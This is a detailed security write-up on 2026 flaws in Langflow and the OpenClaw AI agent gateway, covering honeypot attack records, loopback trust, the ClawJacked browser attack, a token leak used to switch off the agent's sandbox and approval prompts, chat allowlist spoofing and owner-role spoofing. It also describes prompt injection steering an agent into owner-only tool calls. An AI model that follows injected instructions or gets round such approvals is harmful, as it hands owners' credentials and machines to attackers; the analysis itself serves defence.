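The most detailed account is Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). GitHub published the advisory at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026, and within hours Sysdig set up decoy servers running vulnerable copies of Langflow. The first attack arrived at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours after the advisory. Over 48 hours, Sysdig recorded attacks from six IP addresses.

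Four of the addresses sent identical code, which ran a command to show which account the server was using and sent the result to an outside collection point. The code was used for scanning, but it worked by exploiting the flaw. Sysdig suspects that one operator was behind all four addresses.

The other two addresses went further. One listed directories, read the file of system accounts and tried to download a second program from a server prepared in advance. The other copied the environment variables, searched for databases and settings files, and read the secrets in them. On a working Langflow server, these secrets would typically include database passwords and keys for cloud and AI services. Both sent what they took to the same machine, so they too may have belonged to one operator.

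Sysdig recorded attacks on decoy servers and names no victim, although the title of its write-up refers to attackers who "compromised Langflow AI pipelines". The record shows that attackers could run code on a vulnerable server and that at least one was after credentials.

Sysdig also reports that no public exploit existed and that attackers built their own from the advisory's description. Corgea's copy of the advisory contains a complete working demonstration. If the original advisory included that demonstration on 17 March, the attackers had little left to build themselves. The fix had been public in Langflow's source code since 10 March, eight days before the first recorded attack.

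One of the scanner's requests created a new flow, which suggests that the scanner relied on automatic login. The advisory describes how a stranger could use automatic login on a server with default settings to become the superuser, create a public flow and then attack it, without having to find an existing link.

Owners had little time to respond and may have had no fix to install. If NVD is right that version 1.8.2 was still vulnerable, the first fixed stable release was 1.9.0, which CrowdSec dates to 14 April 2026, four weeks after the advisory. Sysdig advised owners to block the function or switch off public flows.

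Between 19 and 31 August 2026, machines in CrowdSec's network reported attempts to exploit the profile-picture flaw from 275 addresses, but CrowdSec says it cannot confirm that any succeeded. Most of the addresses it examined belonged to Amazon's cloud service in Dublin, so there were probably far fewer attackers than addresses. CrowdSec dates the first attack to five months after the advisory, but its detection rule had been running only since 3 August, so it could have missed earlier attempts.

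Attackers also continued to target the code checker. According to Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys*, the security company VulnCheck found attackers using CVE-2026-0768 from 29 August 2026 to steal credentials for cloud and AI services.

CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited and sets deadlines for federal agencies to deal with them. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) shows that CISA added the original checker flaw on 5 May 2025, four weeks after its publication, with a deadline of 26 May. CVE-2026-33017 was not on the list when Sysdig wrote on 19 March 2026, but CISA has since added it. CVE-2026-0770 followed on 21 July. By 27 August the list contained six Langflow flaws, according to CrowdSec. In September, CISA added flaws in two other tools used to run AI systems, LiteLLM and Kestra, according to eSecurity Planet's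 *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

A flaw's inclusion on CISA's list is good evidence that attackers are using it, but CISA counts attempted as well as successful attacks, so the list does not show how many servers attackers broke into. An owner whose server was exposed during these periods should replace its stored credentials and signing key as well as upgrade, because upgrading does not stop an attacker from using secrets already copied.

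## OpenClaw: connections from the same machine treated as the owner's

OpenClaw's gateway could require a password or token from every caller, whereas Langflow left some functions accessible without a login. But the gateway relaxed its checks for connections from the same machine because its developers assumed the owner had made them.

The gateway listens on port 18789 of the loopback address. The programs that normally connect there are the owner's command-line tool, Mac app and browser dashboard, called the control page. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) traces the design to a belief that local access is "inherently trusted".

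In early 2026, OpenClaw's gateway treated connections from 127.0.0.1 as the owner's, even when they came through a reverse proxy or a web browser. That address shows only that a program on the same machine opened the connection, not who gave the program its instructions. A reverse proxy opens connections on behalf of strangers, and a browser runs code from every site its user visits.

### Strangers behind a reverse proxy

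An owner who wants to reach the agent from elsewhere may install a reverse proxy, such as nginx or Caddy, on the same machine. Visitors' connections then reach the gateway from 127.0.0.1, although the proxy usually reports each visitor's real address in a header attached to the request.

Fogel and Cohen (2026), in *Caught in the Wild*, an analysis for the company Pillar Security, compare the gateway's code before and after the repair of 26 January 2026. In outline, it changed like this:

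```
# before
is_local = is_loopback(client_address)

# after
unknown_proxy = has_proxy_headers and sender not in trusted_proxies
is_local = is_loopback(client_address) and not unknown_proxy
```

In the old version, `client_address` was the proxy's own address, so every visitor counted as local and got past the login. The new version does not treat a connection as local if it carries proxy headers from a proxy that the owner has not listed. The fix relies on those headers, so connections forwarded by a program that doesn't add them still count as local.

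The developers fixed a second fault on the same day. The gateway had let everyone in if the owner had set neither a token nor a password. It now requires one of them, and the developers removed the "none" login mode. Fogel and Cohen identify both repairs by code change rather than by release. Version 2026.1.29 came out after both, on 30 January, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). Owners can treat it as the first safe version.

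Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing company Dvuln, had reported the proxy flaw to the developers. O'Reilly searched Shodan, an index of devices that answer on the public internet, for the control panels of Clawdbot, as OpenClaw was then called. The search found hundreds, and O'Reilly examined some by hand. In an interview quoted in *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026), O'Reilly told the journalist Connor Jones that eight had no login and let anyone run commands and read the configuration, while the others had "varying levels of protection".

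MITRE (2026) reports that a researcher could use such a panel to read credentials for connected applications in the configuration file. The researcher could also make the agent use its skills (add-on instructions and programs) by typing into the chat window, and so gained unrestricted control of the container in which the agent ran.

The eight open panels show that some owners had no protection, but they don't show how many had the proxy problem. From outside, a gateway with no token set looks the same as one that treats proxied connections as the owner's. A University of Hong Kong security alert, *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, reports more than 900 instances without authentication. O'Reilly's manual checks don't support that figure, since an exposed panel may still require a login.

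Attackers soon began looking for these gateways. Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy on port 18789 and received the first probes within minutes. One address sent 67% of the traffic. Some callers asked for lists of agents, connected devices and past conversations, using the correct names for the gateway's functions. Others asked for an old version of the connection protocol, apparently to find gateways without the January fixes. Fogel and Cohen suggest that these callers were finding unpatched gateways, but requests to a decoy can't confirm this.

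In January, an intruder who got past the login check could have copied model keys, chat-app tokens and the gateway's own password in one request. The function that returned the configuration sent them in plain text because its developers had assumed that anyone who could call it was trustworthy. By late February, the gateway was removing secrets from that reply, so a failed login check no longer exposed them all at once.

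### ClawJacked: a web page that looked like a local program

ClawJacked (CVE-2026-32025), which Oasis Security disclosed on 26 February 2026, affected owners who had kept their gateway on loopback, whereas the proxy flaw affected those who had opened it to the internet. The ClawJacked attack started when the owner visited a malicious website, and it depended on three conditions.

The connection could work only if the browser allowed it. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading another site's replies unless that site allows it, but they do not apply this rule to WebSockets, connections that stay open so that a page and a server can keep exchanging messages. The browser sends an Origin header naming the page's site, and the server must decide whether to accept the connection.

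A page could therefore try to open a WebSocket to 127.0.0.1 on its visitor's machine. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, a technical paper from Oasis Security (Luz, 2026), reports that Chrome, Edge and most configurations of Firefox allowed this without asking the user. Chrome had begun to ask permission before a public site could send ordinary requests to local addresses, but did not yet do so for WebSockets. Safari blocked the connection if the page had loaded over HTTPS.

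OpenClaw's gateway checked the Origin header only when a client identified itself as the control page or the chat widget. The developers had thought the check unnecessary for the command-line tool and the phone and desktop apps, which do not run in a browser. But the client supplied its own identity, so a malicious page could call itself the command-line tool, and the gateway would ignore the header showing which site the page came from.

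The page also needed the gateway's password, but it could guess without a rate limit. The gateway normally allowed ten attempts a minute and then locked the caller out for five minutes, but it exempted loopback connections and did not record their failed attempts. In Luz's tests, code in a browser made more than 300 guesses a second, enough to try a list of 10,000 passwords in about half a minute. Under the normal limit, the same list would take more than three days, and the victim would have to keep the page open the whole time.

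After guessing the password, the page had to register as a device. A new device normally needs the owner's approval, but the gateway approved local devices automatically. A later section describes a related flaw that let a local device silently gain wider rights.

The attacker then had administrator rights and could read conversations and logs, change settings, schedule jobs and give the agent instructions. Oasis Security tested the attack from an unrelated website. Its code guessed the password, connected with full rights and exchanged messages with the agent without the user seeing anything. The company also says this is equivalent to taking over the whole workstation, which goes somewhat beyond what the test showed. Luz notes that commands sent to a connected device are still subject to that device's security policy, so how much an attacker gained would have depended on what the owner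 had connected and allowed.

The project's own account is more cautious. OSV's *OpenClaw's browser-origin WebSocket auth hardening gap could enable loopback password brute-force chains* (2026) calls the flaw "serious, but conditional", because it worked only if the owner had chosen password login and a guessable password. OpenClaw also offers login with a long random token, which no list of common passwords would contain. The advisory scores the flaw 7.5 under version 3 of CVSS, which treats it as a network attack, and 5.7 under version 4, which treats it as a local one. Either treatment is understandable, since the attacker is on a remote website but the connection begins on the victim's own machine.

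OpenClaw's developers released a fix in version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of the report. The gateway now checks the Origin header on every direct connection from a browser, regardless of how the client identifies itself. It also limits password guesses from browsers, including those over loopback, and no longer pairs a browser client silently unless it is the control page. The Origin check is harder to evade than the old one because the browser sets the header and a page's code cannot change it. Local programs outside the browser kept their exemptions.

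### The same weakness at other entrances

Several other parts of OpenClaw accepted connections from websites over loopback. The relay for an optional browser extension required no token and could expose sensitive data, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-28458* (2026). Version 2026.2.1 fixes this. A malicious site could also use the agent's browser-control functions to open tabs or change cookies until version 2026.2.14, which rejects such requests from outside sites. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-26317*, listening on loopback reduces remote exposure but does not stop requests that begin in the user's browser.

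The release notes in *openclaw/openclaw v2026.2.12* describe another fix to the browser-control functions, which had been available over loopback without a login. The functions require a login from that version on, and OpenClaw automatically creates a token if browser control starts without one.

The developers spent most of February fixing entry points one at a time before they reached the gateway's main connection. Suwansathit and colleagues found this pattern throughout OpenClaw, with each component making its own decisions about trust rather than following a shared policy.

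The fix for ClawJacked covered browsers that connected directly, but not connections through a trusted proxy. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-32302* describes how, on a gateway that relied on such a proxy to identify users, a malicious page could connect through the proxy and inherit the identity of the person browsing. The attacker did not need to guess a password, because the gateway accepted the proxy's identification of the user. Version 2026.3.11 fixes this flaw.

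### A control page that sent its token to strangers

CVE-2026-25253 involved an outgoing connection. OpenClaw's control page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened the page, saved it, connected to it immediately and sent the owner's stored token. If someone who had logged in to the control page clicked a link that named an attacker's server, the page would send their token to that server.

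OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) confirms that the attack worked even on gateways that listened only on loopback. That setting restricts incoming connections, but the leak occurred through an outgoing connection from the victim's browser. The vulnerability scored 8.8.

An attacker with a stolen token could log in directly to a gateway on the public internet, but needed another way to reach one on a private machine. depthfirst, the security company that found the flaw, describes its researcher's method in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). A malicious page collected the token, then used the victim's browser to open a WebSocket to the gateway over loopback. The gateway accepted the connection because the token was valid and it did not restrict connections by origin.

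The token carried administrator rights, including the right to change OpenClaw's safety settings. The researcher's code used it to turn off the sandbox and the prompts that ask the owner to approve dangerous commands, so the attack did not require a flaw in either. The code then ran a command on the host. The attack took milliseconds, and the victim did not have to type or approve anything.

depthfirst's code-analysis software had flagged the leak by following the address through three files. Reading an address from a link, connecting to a saved address and sending a token to one's own gateway are each reasonable. Together they let whoever wrote the link choose where the token went. Someone else found and reported the same flaw independently.

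Version 2026.1.29 asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before the control page connects. This stops the silent leak, although a user who confirms the attacker's address would presumably still send the token. Upgrading does not cancel a stolen token, so depthfirst advises owners who suspect a leak to replace their tokens.

The confirmation prompt did not block the route from a web page through the browser to the local gateway, which was the other half of the attack. ClawJacked used that route later in February, with a guessed password instead of a stolen token.

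### From a tool call to the host

At least one other part of OpenClaw, besides the control page, accepted a gateway address from elsewhere. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University compared the code before and after several repairs and found that three related flaws could form a path from a model's tool call to the owner's machine.

Two of the flaws were in code that connects to a gateway on the agent's behalf. The code that sends outbound messages and the code behind the agent's tools both accepted any address the caller supplied, so a tool call could name an attacker's server. OpenClaw would connect to that server and send it the gateway's token during the opening exchange, much as the control page had done. With the token, the attacker could use the third flaw to change the rules about which commands need approval, and then run commands on the host.

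The study calls this path "unauthenticated", but OSV's *OpenClaw Gateway tool allowed unrestricted gatewayUrl override* (2026), the project's advisory on the address flaw (CVE-2026-26322), stresses that an attacker must first be able to cause a tool call. In a typical installation only the owner, trusted automation or another authenticated user can do that directly. The advisory describes the usual result as a failed connection attempt and does not mention a stolen token.

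The two accounts differ mainly in how they treat the model. An outsider without a login might trigger the tool call through prompt injection, but only if the model followed the hidden instructions, so this path is less certain than a request to an open server. Even so, if the study is right that the opening exchange contained the token, the advisory understates the harm, because the attacker's server would only need to accept the connection.

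Version 2026.2.14 limits the addresses a tool can supply to loopback on the gateway's own port or the remote gateway the owner has configured. To address the third flaw, the developers removed the commands that change approval rules from the route available to ordinary authenticated callers. The study, dated April 2026, describes that change as complete but does not name the release that included it.

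A similar leak appeared in another function months later. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), published on 2 July, reports that OpenClaw could send the gateway's credentials to a loopback address chosen by the model. Any program on the machine can listen on a loopback address, including one that should not have the owner's credentials, though this is still safer than sending them to an outside server.

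### Would keeping the gateway on loopback have helped?

The project's advisory on ClawJacked describes the gateway as "designed for local use and trusted-operator workflows". An owner who follows that design keeps the gateway on loopback and puts no public proxy in front of it. To reach it from another computer, the owner can use an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that requires an account on the gateway's machine.

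| Failure | First safe version | Could it affect an owner who used only loopback and SSH? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse proxy treated as the owner | 2026.1.29 | No |
| ClawJacked | 2026.2.25 | Yes, if the gateway used a guessable password |
| Token sent to an address in a link (CVE-2026-25253) | 2026.1.29 | Yes, if the owner had logged in to the control page |

The advice fully addresses the reverse-proxy failure. An SSH tunnel also makes remote connections look local, but only someone who can log in over SSH can open one.

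It does not protect against ClawJacked or the token leak, in which the attacker's code ran in the owner's browser. A tunnel can also extend the problem to a second computer. While the tunnel is open, the gateway appears at a loopback address on the owner's laptop, where pages in the laptop's browser can try to connect to it. Those connections would reach the gateway from its own machine, just as the owner's do.

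An owner whose gateway listened on loopback could have avoided ClawJacked by using a random token instead of a password, but that would not have prevented CVE-2026-25253, which leaked the token. Without the patches, the owner could have avoided both only by never opening an untrusted page in a browser that could reach the gateway, which is difficult for people who run the agent on the computer they use every day.

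## OpenClaw: callers who could declare themselves the owner

ClawJacked worked partly because a web page could identify itself to OpenClaw's gateway as the command-line tool. Two other parts of OpenClaw also relied on callers' own claims about their identity. Its chat channels recognised approved senders by names that other people could adopt. On the owner's machine, OpenClaw accepted a local program's claim about whether it was acting for the owner.

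### Chat senders recognised by name

An owner can restrict who may message the agent by listing approved senders in the `allowFrom` setting. Messaging platforms usually send each message with a permanent ID, which the platform assigns to the account, and a name, which the user chooses. Names are easier to type and remember, and several of OpenClaw's channel adapters accepted either identifier.

On Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organisations can host themselves, each message includes a permanent `actor.id` and an `actor.name` that the sender can edit. Suppose an owner approves a colleague whose permanent ID is "alice". Mallory, who has an ordinary account on the same server, changes the account's display name to "alice" and writes to the agent. OpenClaw doesn't find Mallory's ID on the approved list, but it then checks the display name, finds a match and lets the message through.

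In outline, the check and its repair looked like this:

```
# before
allowed = sender.id in allow_list or sender.name in allow_list

# after
allowed = sender.id in allow_list
```

This flaw, CVE-2026-28474, affected only owners who had installed the Nextcloud Talk plugin, which is separate from the main program. OSV's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026) lists plugin version 2026.2.6 as the fix.

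Telegram gives each account a permanent number and lets the user add a username such as @alice. Usernames are unique, but a user can give one up and someone else can then claim it. If an owner approved @alice and Alice later dropped the name, whoever registered it next could use the agent without any change to the owner's settings.

OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026) describes CVE-2026-28480. OpenClaw 2026.2.14 fixes the flaw by accepting only numeric IDs. Under CVSS version 4, the Telegram flaw scored 6.9 and the Nextcloud flaw scored 9.3. The scores differ only because the scorers rated the expected harm low for Telegram and high for Nextcloud, although both flaws let an impostor talk to the owner's agent.

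How much harm that conversation can do depends on the agent's tools. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, only the owner can use the tools for scheduling jobs or configuring the gateway, whatever the settings. But everyone who can message an agent shares its remaining tools, which may include a shell or access to files. Direct messages from different people go into one conversation unless the settings separate them, so an impostor might be able to ask about the owner's earlier messages. OpenClaw's command-line setup now turns on that separation if the owner has not chosen a setting.

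### A test that recorded the flaw as a feature

OpenClaw's developers deliberately accepted senders by name. The Nextcloud Talk code listed "name" as a valid reason for admitting a sender, and the tests for it passed. For Telegram, the title of an automated test described allowing group messages from senders listed by username.

Suwansathit and colleagues found that the developers had kept the Telegram test but reversed its expected result. The developers retitled it to say that the software blocks such messages, and changed the number that should get through from one to zero. The old test could not have revealed the flaw, because it checked for behavior that the developers had mistakenly intended.

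Both repairs mainly removed code. For Nextcloud Talk, the developers stopped passing the display name to the function that checks the list. They also removed "name" from the results it can return. The compiler now reports an error if other code still expects a match by name, which makes it harder for a later change to restore the flaw by accident.

On Telegram, just removing the username check would have locked out every sender an owner had listed by username, so the developers extended a repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, to look up each listed username and replace it with the account's numeric ID. OpenClaw's security audit also warns owners about names left in old settings.

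The conversion needs the owner's Telegram bot token and can fail. It also cannot check that a username still belongs to the person the owner approved. If a stranger had claimed @alice before the owner ran the command, the lookup would presumably return the stranger's ID, and the new settings would admit the stranger permanently. Owners who convert an old list should confirm the resulting IDs with the people they meant to approve.

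Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 13 advisories to changeable names. The other affected channels include Google Chat, Feishu, Discord, Matrix and iMessage. The full number is probably higher, because the 13 come from a group of 35 advisories on messaging channels, which matches the study's count for February, and that count had more than tripled by mid-April. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* counts more than 60 allowlist bypasses across over 20 messaging platforms, but that figure includes other causes, such as adapters that did not verify that a message came from the platform.

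The error recurred because each adapter had its own access check, as did OpenClaw's other entry points. AISLE, the security company whose researcher reported the Nextcloud flaw, describes several of OpenClaw's access checks as "different implementations of the same question".

### The same error after names were switched off

Some early fixes left name matching in place. OpenClaw simplified Discord names before comparing them, so two different names could become identical and one user could pass for another. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425* (2026), version 2026.2.22 made the runtime use a permanent ID instead of a name whenever it could look one up, but kept name entries working for compatibility. The security audit began to warn about name entries, including any among the senders the owner had approved with a pairing code.

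The developers then made a broader change, OpenClaw's *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in*, so that `allowFrom` matched only IDs by default. Owners who still wanted to match names had to turn on `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`. The change history in OpenClaw's *Slack* (2026) shows that on 24 February the developers were updating the documentation to reflect the new default.

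The security engineer Philip Garabandic later found the same problem in five more integrations: Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams. He used an AI-driven tool that searched OpenClaw's code for repeats of earlier vulnerabilities, according to IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026).

VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access*, a news article based on a published analysis of the flaws, explains how names could still matter even if an adapter compared only permanent IDs when checking incoming messages. If the owner had listed a name, the adapter looked up the matching ID when the software started.

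Suppose the owner of a Slack agent has listed "alice" as an approved sender. Mallory changes her own display name to "alice" and waits for the software to restart. On startup, the adapter searches for an account called "alice", finds Mallory's and adds its ID to the list of approved senders. It then correctly checks each message by ID, and admits Mallory because her ID is on the list. The real Alice may lose access, which could be the first sign that something is wrong.

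SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53823* explains the Slack flaw differently. It says that OpenClaw compared the display name on each incoming message with the list, and that the fix made IDs the default and name matching optional. The project's history dates that change to February, more than two months before the Slack fix, so the startup explanation is more plausible. However, the startup explanation comes from a secondary source, and the project's advisory, which says only that list entries "could bind to mutable display names", is too brief to confirm it.

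IANS reports that attackers needed the name of just one trusted user. They also needed an account on the relevant service, such as one in the owner's Slack workspace. If OpenClaw used names only at startup, attackers also had to wait for a restart.

OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) lists 2026.5.3 as the first patched version for Slack, and OSV's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.5.3* (2026) gives the same version for Zalo. Discord users need 2026.5.7, according to OSV's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.5.7* (2026). GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) covers the Matrix flaw. IANS reports that the maintainers have fixed all five flaws by requiring IDs to match. Owners can also remove the risk by listing permanent IDs, because the software then has no name to look up.

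### How a program could call itself the owner

OpenClaw had a similar flaw in how it handled programs on the owner's machine. The runtime includes an MCP server that listens on loopback and gives local programs access to the agent's tools. When the runtime hands part of an agent's work to a child process, that process can request tools from this server.

Some of those tools are for the owner only, so the server has to know whether the child process is acting for the owner or for another sender. Before version 2026.4.22, it took the answer from the child process. The security company Cyera found this flaw, CVE-2026-44118. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* and an analysis of the repair by the security company Miggo show how the information travelled:

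1. An environment variable, `OPENCLAW_MCP_SENDER_IS_OWNER`, recorded whether the sender was the owner.
2. The child process inherited this variable when it started. It also held a bearer token for the MCP server.
3. The child process's requests to the server carried the value in a header.
4. The server checked the token, then read the header and treated the caller as the owner if the value was "true".
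5. The permission check for owner-only tools used that result.

The flaw arises between the second and third steps. A process can change its own copy of an environment variable and put any value in the headers of its requests. Even if the runtime set the value correctly, the server could not check whether the child process had altered it.

Every local program used the same token, so OpenClaw could not use it to tell whether a caller was the owner. According to Miggo, the token confirmed that a request came from a legitimate local program but did not show the sender's role. Authentication therefore worked but authorization did not, as on the household server where Ben could enter Ana's name.

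Suppose Ben, an approved sender, asks the agent to process a file, and the runtime starts a child process with the owner value set to "false". A malicious plugin runs code in that process that changes the value to "true" and asks the scheduler to run a job every night. The token is genuine and the header identifies the caller as the owner, so the server creates the job.

A caller who did this could change the gateway's configuration and security policy, schedule agent runs, and manage connected devices and the places where commands run. Scheduling is especially useful to an intruder because scheduled runs continue after the child process ends.

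### What an attacker needed first

To exploit this flaw, an attacker had to reach the MCP server on loopback and control a process that already held a valid token, so a stranger on the internet could not get in with this flaw alone. Cyera describes it as the second stage of an attack, after the attacker has gained a foothold through prompt injection or a malicious plugin. Cyera reported it with three other flaws that could then expose secrets or let the attacker read and write files outside the sandbox.

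By Cyera's own account, code running within OpenClaw also needed a valid token to take control of the agent, so its suggestion that any successful code execution could lead to control is too broad. Prompt injection would have been enough only if the manipulated model could run code or send requests that altered the owner value.

The flaw also mattered less where the owner had not set up a sandbox, because malicious code running under the owner's account could probably edit the gateway's settings file without pretending to be the owner. OpenClaw's documentation treats anyone who can change that file as a trusted operator. Where the owner had confined the child process but the process could still reach the MCP server, an attacker could use the flaw to get around the confinement.

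VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.4.22* gives the flaw a CVSS v4 score of 8.5, while the project's advisory lists a score of 7.8. Both are rated High.

### Two tokens instead of one

Cyera reported the flaw on 22 April 2026, and OpenClaw published its advisory and merged the fix the next day. In outline, the server's check changed like this:

```
# before
if request.token != shared_token:
    return reject(request)
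is_owner = request.header("sender-is-owner") == "true"

# after
if request.token == owner_token:
    is_owner = True
elif request.token == non_owner_token:
    is_owner = False
else:
    return reject(request)
```

The runtime now creates one token for programs acting for the owner and another for programs acting for anyone else. The server determines the caller's role from the token alone. The runtime no longer sends the header, and the server ignores it if a program adds it.

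In the example with Ben, the child process would now receive the non-owner token. The malicious code could still write "true" in a header, but this would have no effect. To pass as the owner, it would have to steal the owner token.

### An advisory titled after its repair

The flawed version of OpenClaw derived the owner's role from a header. The project's advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *OpenClaw*, is titled "MCP loopback owner context is derived from server-issued bearer tokens", which describes the repaired version.

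The advisory's text explains the flaw correctly, but VulnCheck repeated the wording of the advisory's title in the CVE record it supplied. The record says that OpenClaw derived the role from "spoofable server-issued bearer tokens" and, in the next sentence, that callers manipulated the header. Tenable's *CVE-2026-44118* (2026) repeats both sentences. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-44118* goes further and attributes the attack to "spoofed bearer tokens".

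An attacker did not need to forge a token. An administrator who relied on these descriptions might replace the tokens and leave the server unpatched. That would not help, because the attacker's process would still hold a valid token. An auditor might inspect a patched server, see that it derives roles from tokens, and report the fix as the vulnerability.

NVD's *CVE-2026-44118* (2026) names VulnCheck as its source, and Tenable cites MITRE and NVD. Their shared wording therefore goes back to one description, and the number of databases that repeat it is not evidence that it is correct.

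### Flaws that the new tokens did not prevent

The new tokens let the server reliably read a caller's role. To keep other callers from using owner-only tools, OpenClaw also had to apply the owner-only rule to every request and give each program the right token. Later advisories reported failures in both.

In CVE-2026-53818, a program without owner rights could reach the MCP server by a path that skipped the owner-only policy and other checks meant to run before a tool call, so it did not need to impersonate the owner. Exploit Intel's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.4.24* (2026) lists every version before 2026.4.24 as affected, including 2026.4.22, which introduced the two tokens. It classifies the flaw as missing authorization and scores it 6.6.

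According to the project's advisory, which Corgea reproduces, the practical harm depends on whether less trusted input can reach that path. If only the owner uses the agent and its programs handle only the owner's material, skipping the rule gives nobody new rights. The risk is greater when the agent serves several people or runs third-party code.

CVE-2026-53814 concerned the choice of token. OpenClaw can accept hooks, which are requests from outside services that start an agent run. For example, an owner might let a software build service request a summary of each failed build. The service presents a hook token, which should give it fewer rights than the owner has.

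Before version 2026.5.20, some of these runs received the owner's token for the MCP server. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53814* explains that the gateway accepted the hook token, started a command-line program for the run and gave that program the same MCP token it used for the owner's sessions. When the program requested an owner-only tool, the server recognised the token, assigned the owner's role and allowed the request.

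The check introduced in 2026.4.22 worked as designed here. It correctly identified the token's role, but it depends on the gateway attaching the right token to each run, and the gateway had attached the wrong one.

The caller also did not need access to the owner's machine or have to alter anything. According to the advisory reproduced by Corgea, the attack required enabled hooks, a valid hook token and a configuration that let the run use one of OpenClaw's bundled command-line programs. The reported demonstration used the scheduler, an example of a tool that only the owner should control. The flaw scored 8.4.

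People without a hook token might also have been able to exploit the flaw. OpenClaw warns owners to treat the content of hook requests as untrusted, even from their own systems, because it may include text from emails or web pages. If a mail service started a run for each new email, a stranger could have emailed instructions, and a model that followed them could have used the owner's tools. The advisory does not describe this attack.

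Version 2026.5.20 gives programs started by hooks the non-owner token. MITRE's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.5.20* (2026) dates the public CVE record to 11 June, some time after the owner header was fixed. Vladimir Eli Tokarev, whom OpenClaw credits with reporting the header flaw, also reported the hook flaw.

| Flaw | Token the program held | Role the server assigned | Owner-only rule | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
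| CVE-2026-44118 | One shared by all local programs | Whatever the program claimed | Applied | 2026.4.22 |
| CVE-2026-53818 | Non-owner | Non-owner | Skipped | 2026.4.24 |
| CVE-2026-53814 | The owner's, given to a hook run | Owner | Applied | 2026.5.20 |

The row for CVE-2026-53818 describes a server that already had the two tokens.

### Owner status carried over from another channel

OpenClaw also assigned the owner's role too widely in chat. The `ownerAllowFrom` setting determines which senders may use owner commands, and a wildcard in it allows everyone. According to the project's advisory for CVE-2026-53854, as reproduced by Corgea, senders on the built-in web chat or an internal channel could inherit a wildcard that the owner had meant for a different channel.

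Suppose an owner sets the wildcard for a private channel that nobody else can join, where it is harmless. Anyone else who can use the web chat could then run owner commands there without changing their name or presenting a false credential, because OpenClaw would apply the private channel's setting to the web chat.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53854* (2026) lists 2026.4.25 as the fixed version and rates the flaw Medium (6.5 under CVSS version 3). The flaw affected only owners who had used the wildcard. They can also reduce the risk by replacing the wildcard with a list of permanent sender IDs, which limits owner commands to the listed accounts even if the setting reaches another channel.

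## OpenClaw: limited operator accounts that gained administrator powers

The two tokens introduced in version 2026.4.22 separated programs acting for the owner from all others. Some owners need finer distinctions, such as letting a colleague chat with the agent but not reconfigure it, or letting a wall display show only the agent's status. OpenClaw offers scopes for this purpose. Between late February and May 2026, its developers fixed a series of flaws that let callers exceed their scopes, in most cases to gain administrator powers.

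### What scopes and owner-only tools control

OpenClaw's documentation now defines ten scopes, including read, write and admin. The write scope includes read access. The "approvals" scope lets an operator decide whether the agent may run a command that needs a person's consent, and the "pairing" scope lets an operator admit new devices.

Every gateway function has a minimum scope, which the gateway checks before the function starts. A caller with write scope can start an ordinary agent run but needs admin scope to reset the conversation through the same function. Write scope also lets a caller send most commands to a connected phone or Mac, but not browse its folders.

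Scopes limit the gateway functions that a connection can call. A separate owner-only rule limits the tools that the model can use once a run has begun, and it covers the `gateway` tool and the scheduler.

When a chat message starts a run, the runtime can check the sender against its list of owners. When a program connects to the gateway, the runtime must instead use the program's scopes to decide whether it counts as the owner. Some versions before 2026.3.23 made this decision incorrectly. In 2026.3.23, a program counted as the owner only if it had the admin scope, according to GitLab's *GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83* (2026).

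### An agent that lent its rights to the caller

CVE-2026-32051 affected owners who had issued tokens with limited scopes. For example, an office dashboard might have a token with the write scope so that it can pass staff questions to the agent. If the dashboard tries to change the gateway's configuration, the gateway refuses because that requires the admin scope.

But the dashboard is allowed to start an agent run, so it asks the agent to create a job that emails new files to an outside address every night. The gateway confirms that the dashboard has the write scope and starts the run. The model then calls the scheduler. The runtime should refuse the call because the caller is not the owner, but in version 2026.2.26 and earlier it created the job.

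Corgea's *OpenClaw's authorization mismatch allowed write-scope agent runs to reach owner-only tools*, a copy of the project's advisory, confirms that callers could reach both the scheduler and the `gateway` tool in this way. It does not explain the cause in detail, but OpenClaw's source code suggests one. The function that started agent runs contained a fixed value marking the sender as the owner. This was correct when the owner typed a command on the same machine, but not when a program with limited scopes made the request. The developers later replaced the fixed value with the caller's actual status.

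OpenClaw's developers had already moved the owner-only rule into one central policy in version 2026.2.19. If the fixed value was the cause, that policy could not have stopped the attack, because a caller wrongly labelled as the owner would have passed its check.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own rights to act for a caller that has fewer. The dashboard was allowed to start a run, and the runtime, which was the deputy, was allowed to create scheduled jobs, but nothing checked whether the dashboard was allowed to have a job created. Version 2026.3.1 fixes the flaw by enforcing the owner-only rule consistently during agent runs.

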